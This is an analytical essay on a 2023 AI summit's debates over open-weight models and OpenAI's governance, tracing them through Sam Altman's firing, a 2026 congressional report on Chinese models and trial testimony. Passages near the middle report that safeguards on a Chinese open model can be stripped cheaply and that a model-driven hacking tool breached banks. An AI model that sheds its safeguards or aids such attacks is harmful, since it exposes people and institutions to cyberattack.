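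Suleyman mostly objected to the tone of Andreessen's essay. According to Newcomer, he liked its praise for people who build things but found it "unnecessarily hyperbolic, and polarizing". He asked why Andreessen needed the language of "truth" and "lies" on a complicated subject that smart people disagree about, and thought it would isolate the industry further.

Neither man answers Andreessen's argument that delaying AI would cause deaths in his recorded comments. The argument is a serious one and has much in common with Hoffman's portfolio view of risk. But it leaves out the people an accident would harm, so it can't be used to decide how fast AI development should go.

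### Whether to publish the weights

Ghodsi began his case for open models by saying that developers know how they built their models but not exactly why they work. He agreed with Newcomer that this was terrifying. He didn't trust two or four companies with secret models to work it out, and wanted laboratories all over the world to study how to understand, control and align the models. Rao added that closing models off would cause the harm people were trying to prevent, because fewer people would work on the problem.

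The strongest part of Ghodsi's argument is the practical point that researchers with a model's weights can examine and alter its inner workings, while those using it through a company's website see only its answers. His historical evidence is weaker. He cited the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but in that paper Google published a method. A company can publish its methods and still keep its best model's weights private or share them only with selected researchers.

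Ghodsi feared that governments would ban open models altogether, which he called "horrible". He had heard of serious discussions in several countries and thought that opponents of open models were winning some of them, because the biggest companies were telling regulators that their own products were dangerous. The executive order left the question open and told the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. In July 2024, the department recommended watching the risks without restricting such models for the time being.

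Khosla was "very much against open sourcing" AI because he thought it would help China in a "techno-economic war" with America. He said that slowing China down by six months or a year would be good for America. He presented his opposition as a change from his usual position. His firm had been the first investor in GitLab, an open-source company, and he had co-founded Sun Microsystems, which he said had "literally started the open source movement" with its file-sharing software in the 1980s. This is an exaggeration, since programmers at Berkeley were sharing their version of Unix before Sun existed.

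Ghodsi had already answered the point about China that morning by asking whether you would rather other countries used your technology or built their own.

Both men could be right, since openness may make a rival both more capable and more dependent. Keeping the weights private would delay a rival that couldn't manage without help, but if the rival could, the United States would give up influence and gain little. Some evidence for Khosla's view came in November 2023, when the Chinese startup 01.AI released a model based on the architecture of Llama, a family of downloadable models from the American company Meta. But Khosla didn't mention that secrecy would also deprive American researchers and startups of the same models.

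Each man's position also suited his business. Databricks had released an open model, Dolly, and good free models brought in customers for MosaicML's training software. Khosla had backed OpenAI, which sold access to closed models that competed with the free ones.

Suleyman called open source "the engine of progress" and saw no reason to interfere with it, even though Inflection was building its own closed model, which free competitors could make harder to sell. He did say it was unclear whether anyone could put guardrails on a model once it was freely available to download. According to Newcomer's summary, he thought this might become a concern in about a decade.

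### Chinese models in American companies

On 20 November 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published an investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They had started it in April, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The three companies they examined were Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026).

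IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that it would need six months to replace one that is built into a larger system. Neither company has paid the Chinese developers anything.

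Americans have built on Chinese models, whereas Ghodsi expected in 2023 that foreigners would build on American models if those were open. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also treats the spread of these Chinese models as a deliberate strategy by China to create lasting dependence. A company can keep running weights it has already downloaded, which limits the dependence, but DoorDash's estimate suggests that switching to other models would take real work.

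The chairs shared Khosla's fear of China, but their position on open models was much closer to Ghodsi's. They found that no American open model matched the Chinese ones on price and performance. In their first group of recommendations, they called for building an American alternative, including a national effort to develop open-weight models.

Khosla's forecast of a six- to twelve-month delay is harder to check, because nobody knows how quickly China would have advanced if American companies had published all their best models. The committee says that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect the outputs of leading American models and copy their abilities. Under his plan, OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore keep their weights private and still lose some of their advantage through the answers they sold.

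In at least one area, the remaining gap was small. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairs concluded that the United States could no longer assume a safe six-month lead. Five months is close to six, though, and even a short delay helps if people use it to fix their software.

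Suleyman was right about the guardrails, but the problem arrived in three years rather than the ten he forecast. The committee says that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. It also cites public reports that an attacker breached several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 with an open-source hacking tool that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

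None of this tests Ghodsi's main argument, that many researchers with open weights would learn to understand and align models sooner than a few secretive companies could. No one can say whether a ban would have stopped "all innovation", as he predicted, because the United States never imposed one. The committee does mention that China's government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

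## OpenAI at the summit and after Altman's firing

People at the summit mostly discussed OpenAI as a business. They wanted to know whether it would crush their startups and whether its partnership with Microsoft would last. Newcomer also asked Khosla about the company's unusual structure, but Khosla dismissed the question.

### Hoffman on Microsoft

Hoffman told Newcomer that OpenAI's lead wasn't stopping anyone from competing with it. But he warned founders against building a "thin wrapper", a product that adds little to another company's model. He said they needed something more substantial, such as a close fit with a customer's existing software.

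Newcomer then asked whether the partnership might turn out like Steve Jobs's return to Apple, with Altman becoming "the future of Microsoft". Apple had bought Jobs's company NeXT, and Jobs was soon running Apple. Hoffman preferred to compare the partnership to that of Windows software and Intel chips, which dominated personal computers for decades. He said Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had worked hard to align their interests, so the two companies would "more or less succeed together or not succeed together". He quickly added that he expected them to succeed.

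Hoffman's comparison is less reassuring than he meant it to be, because Microsoft kept thriving after Intel missed the smartphone and fell behind in AI chips. Microsoft also found a way to gain from OpenAI's collapse in less than a week. On the day of the firing, Nadella said Microsoft had a long-term agreement with full access to everything it needed, and two days later he gave Altman a research team to run. If OpenAI's staff had followed Altman, Microsoft would have got the people without buying the company, and Newcomer's comparison would have been better than Hoffman's.

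### Khosla and the $5 billion limit

Khosla said his investment, which he decided on in 2018, was "clearly a bet on Sam". He also liked Altman's co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and "more than anything" he had long believed that AI might replace essentially all human expertise. When Newcomer asked whether the nonprofit structure had worried him, he said "people get hung up on structure", which he thought was the wrong way to look at a company that might change the world.

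In 2015, OpenAI's founders considered making it a government project or a venture-backed startup, according to *OpenAI's alignment problem*, an essay by Casey Newton in Platformer. They saw no feasible way to get a government project and didn't want a single profit-making company to control superintelligence, so they set up a nonprofit. Four years later they needed more money than donors would give, and created a for-profit company underneath it. The nonprofit's board controlled both and could dismiss the chief executive. Its duty was to the mission of building safe and widely beneficial AGI, even when that was bad for investors.

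OpenAI also capped investors' profits. Khosla's firm had invested $50 million and could get back at most $5 billion, or 100 times its money. Khosla said an investor could make 50 such bets, lose 49 of them and still do fine. If the bets are the same size and the winner reaches the cap, the investor gets back twice the total invested. If every other bet loses everything, a 1% chance of success is enough to break even on average.

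The cap would cost Khosla nothing unless OpenAI became one of the most profitable investments ever made, which helps explain why he didn't mind it. The board's powers were a more immediate risk, because the directors could remove Altman, whom he had backed, at any time.

### The speakers who had sat on the board

Hoffman had been a director of OpenAI until March 2023. Karnofsky was also a former director, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI at least $30 million in its early years, according to Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*. Adam D'Angelo, who spoke at the March summit, was still a director in November. The other five directors were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, a strategy director at a Georgetown University research centre.

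Hoffman's departure from the board may have affected whether Altman was fired. Shivon Zilis, a technology investor, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, also left in 2023, and none of the three was replaced. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove another director without warning. With six directors, that took four votes, and Altman's opponents had four. With nine, they would have needed a fifth, and Hoffman probably would not have provided it, judging by the confidence in Altman he expressed on stage.

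### Altman at the dinner

Altman wasn't on the programme, but he came to the networking session and the speakers' dinner that Wednesday evening. In two sentences of his recap, Newcomer wrote that Altman "made a brief appearance" and described overhearing a startup's chief executive begin to compare Altman to Taylor Swift.

After the firing, Newcomer wrote about the visit again, saying that Altman "was well-dressed and seemed in good spirits". Fortune quoted this description in its report on 17 November and cited the dinner, along with OpenAI's developer day the week before, to show that the departure had apparently been unexpected. A day later, Mollman (2023), in *What Sam Altman said about AI at a CEO summit*, similarly looked back at Altman's appearance at an APEC event on 16 November.

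Altman's good mood is decent evidence that he didn't know what was coming, but it isn't evidence of what the directors were thinking. It fits his statement two months later that the firing had caught him "off guard", reported in *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was 'wild'* (Pringle, 2024). Sutskever, one of the directors, testified in 2026 that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (Reuters, 2026). By the time of the dinner, where guests treated Altman as a celebrity, Sutskever had already spent months on the case against him.

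### Five days in November

| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | The board dismisses Altman and makes Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removes Brockman as chairman, and he resigns from the company hours later. |
| Saturday 18 November | Investors press for Altman's return. |
| Sunday 19 November | Altman negotiates at OpenAI's offices, but the board appoints Emmett Shear, co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as chief executive. Microsoft announces that Altman and Brockman will lead a new research team. |
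| Monday 20 November | About 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees threaten to leave unless the board resigns. Sutskever signs their letter and apologises for his part in the firing. |
| Wednesday 22 November | OpenAI announces that Altman will return under a new board made up of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, the economist Lawrence Summers, and D'Angelo. |

D'Angelo was the only member of the old board to keep his seat, as Fortune noted.

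The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but couldn't make anyone work for his replacement. The staff had jobs available elsewhere, and the crisis also endangered a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman later said on a podcast that the board could legally fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this "its own kind of governance failure", according to California Insider. Khosla was partly right about structure, since the formal rules proved ineffective within a week, but the crisis wouldn't have happened without them.

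### How people reread the summit

While Altman's allies were campaigning for his return, Newcomer argued in *Give OpenAI's Board Some Time* against rushing. He pointed out that Altman had cited the nonprofit's control when he told Congress that OpenAI could be trusted, and argued that it made little sense to praise the board as a safeguard and then object when it acted as one. He also listed earlier breaks with Altman, including the departure of Anthropic's founders and, according to one unnamed source, a request that Altman leave Y Combinator, the startup incubator he had run.

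Newcomer thought the directors had "bungled" their public explanation and should give a better one. But his sources said some directors felt unable to oversee the company because they couldn't believe what Altman told them. He expected the essay to make him unpopular in Silicon Valley. He also ran a conference for people who mostly wanted Altman back, so he had a business reason not to write it, which makes his judgement more credible.

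Khosla took the opposite side, posting that his firm wanted Altman back at OpenAI but would support him in whatever he did next. In an opinion piece for The Information, a technology news site, he wrote that "the wrong boards can damage companies" and blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its members were early funders of research on AI risk. The extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of AI* repeats his promise on stage of free doctors and nearly free tutors.

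Five days earlier, Khosla had said that structure didn't matter. But it mattered even if he was now complaining about the people on the board, because it gave them authority over a company worth tens of billions of dollars even though they represented none of its investors.

His explanation also accounts for only two of the four votes to fire Altman. Toner and McCauley had worked in the effective altruism movement, but D'Angelo had no deep ties to it, and Sutskever was one of the founders Khosla had praised on stage. Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* similarly notes that the majority included someone who had worked with Altman for eight years.

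Casey Newton interviewed Karnofsky on stage on the 15th and Altman the same day for his podcast *Hard Fork*. Less than two months before, he had publicly asked Toner whether she would use her power to stop OpenAI's work on AGI, and hadn't got an answer. His question was similar to the problem Karnofsky raised with his red lines, except that OpenAI already had a body with the authority to stop the work.

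In his Platformer essay, Newton wrote that the board had "overplayed its hand" and failed to look after OpenAI as an institution. But he thought the board had good reason to worry. Altman was raising money for a separate venture to make AI chips, which might speed up AI development across the industry, while running an organisation that was meant to develop AI cautiously. Newton considered this an obvious conflict, whatever Altman had told the board about it.

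Newcomer released the Hoffman and Khosla interviews as a podcast on 30 November. He reminded listeners that he had recorded both before the "blow up" at OpenAI and asked them to "listen with that in mind". In early December, Newcomer wrote that many of the core questions about AI were still the same: how much better models could get, who could compete with OpenAI, how companies would make money, whether governments should regulate more, and whether to worry about existential risk. His list left out who could overrule the head of a leading AI company, which was the question the crisis had raised most sharply.

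He did make one small change, to how he described Karnofsky. His recap on 17 November had introduced Karnofsky as the husband of an Anthropic co-founder, but in December he called him a "former OpenAI board member". Both descriptions were already true in November, but the firing had made Karnofsky's time on the board more interesting.

### Was it a fight between safety and speed?

Many people immediately saw the firing as a battle between cautious directors and an ambitious chief executive. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wondered whether it was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", according to Roberts (2023). ("EA" is effective altruism, and a "decel" is someone who wants to slow technology down.) In *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, the philosopher Toby Ord, a co-founder of effective altruism, describes the crisis as, to some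 extent, "a collision course that had been set for a long time".

Some evidence supported this reading. Sutskever told staff that the removal was necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity". Newton also cited reports that Sutskever was furious about the custom chatbots OpenAI had announced at its developer day, because they were a step towards AI agents.

The board gave a different reason, saying that Altman "was not consistently candid" with the directors and that this had hindered their work. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told employees that the decision had nothing to do with safety, finances or malfeasance, and blamed a breakdown in communication. Lightcap wanted Altman back, so he had a motive to play the matter down. Shear said that the directors had not acted over "any specific disagreement on safety". His denial is more credible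 because the board had just hired him, but it doesn't rule out a more general worry about safety.

The new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". According to OpenAI's summary, the firing resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI never published a full report, so outsiders have only the company's own summary of the review.

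Toner gave her side in May 2024, saying Altman had not told the board that he owned OpenAI's startup fund and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She repeated some of this under oath in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, another co-founder, who accused OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the nonprofit mission. At the 2026 trial, Daily Journal reported, jurors heard her say that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch, a year before the firing, from social media. Fortune (2026) reported that she described a pattern of behaviour rather than a single offence.

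Other witnesses supported her. Murati was concerned that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever had compiled a 52-page document for the board about what he considered Altman's lying and his habit of setting executives against each other. He testified that this conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*.

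Murati also described a case that involved both candour and safety. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, Altman told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked under oath whether he was telling the truth, she said no.

Altman denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. There are reasons to be careful with his accusers too, since Murati and Sutskever now run competing companies. The witnesses are also less independent than they look. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* reports Toner's testimony that those two had supplied the documents behind the board's decision. But Sutskever had a great deal to lose. TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026) puts his vested OpenAI shares at $4 billion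 when he voted, which makes it hard to believe he acted lightly and may help explain why he changed sides three days later.

On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether Altman had misled anyone.

The evidence supports the board's stated reason for firing Altman much better than it supports the theory of a coup by people who wanted to slow AI down. The directors complained mostly about what Altman hadn't told them or had told them falsely. Even their complaint about ChatGPT was that nobody had informed them of the launch. If the quarrel had been about speed, one would expect them to have complained mainly about a particular model or release date.

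But candour mattered so much in large part because of safety. OpenAI's directors were supposed to judge whether its models were safe, and for that they relied on what managers told them, whereas the directors of an ordinary company can check a chief executive's word against sales and profits. Newcomer had made much the same argument during the crisis, writing that the possibility of existential risk made any breakdown in trust more dangerous.

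### OpenAI's structure now

OpenAI abandoned the capped-profit arrangement in October 2025. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares and Microsoft received 27%. Later share issues have since reduced the Foundation's stake to 22.5% and Microsoft's to 23.3%. Employees and other investors own the rest.

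Investors now have ordinary shares, whose returns are not capped. Before the conversion, a guest on Masters of Scale explained that an investor's stake in such shares can rise a thousandfold if the company's value does. Khosla's $50 million would then become $50 billion, before dilution by new shares, instead of the $5 billion he had called "fine".

The Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, so a nonprofit still has formal control. At the time of the conversion, however, nearly the same people, including Altman, sat on both boards. If directors tried to dismiss him again, staff and investors could refuse to accept the decision, as they did in 2023, and both groups now have more money at stake.
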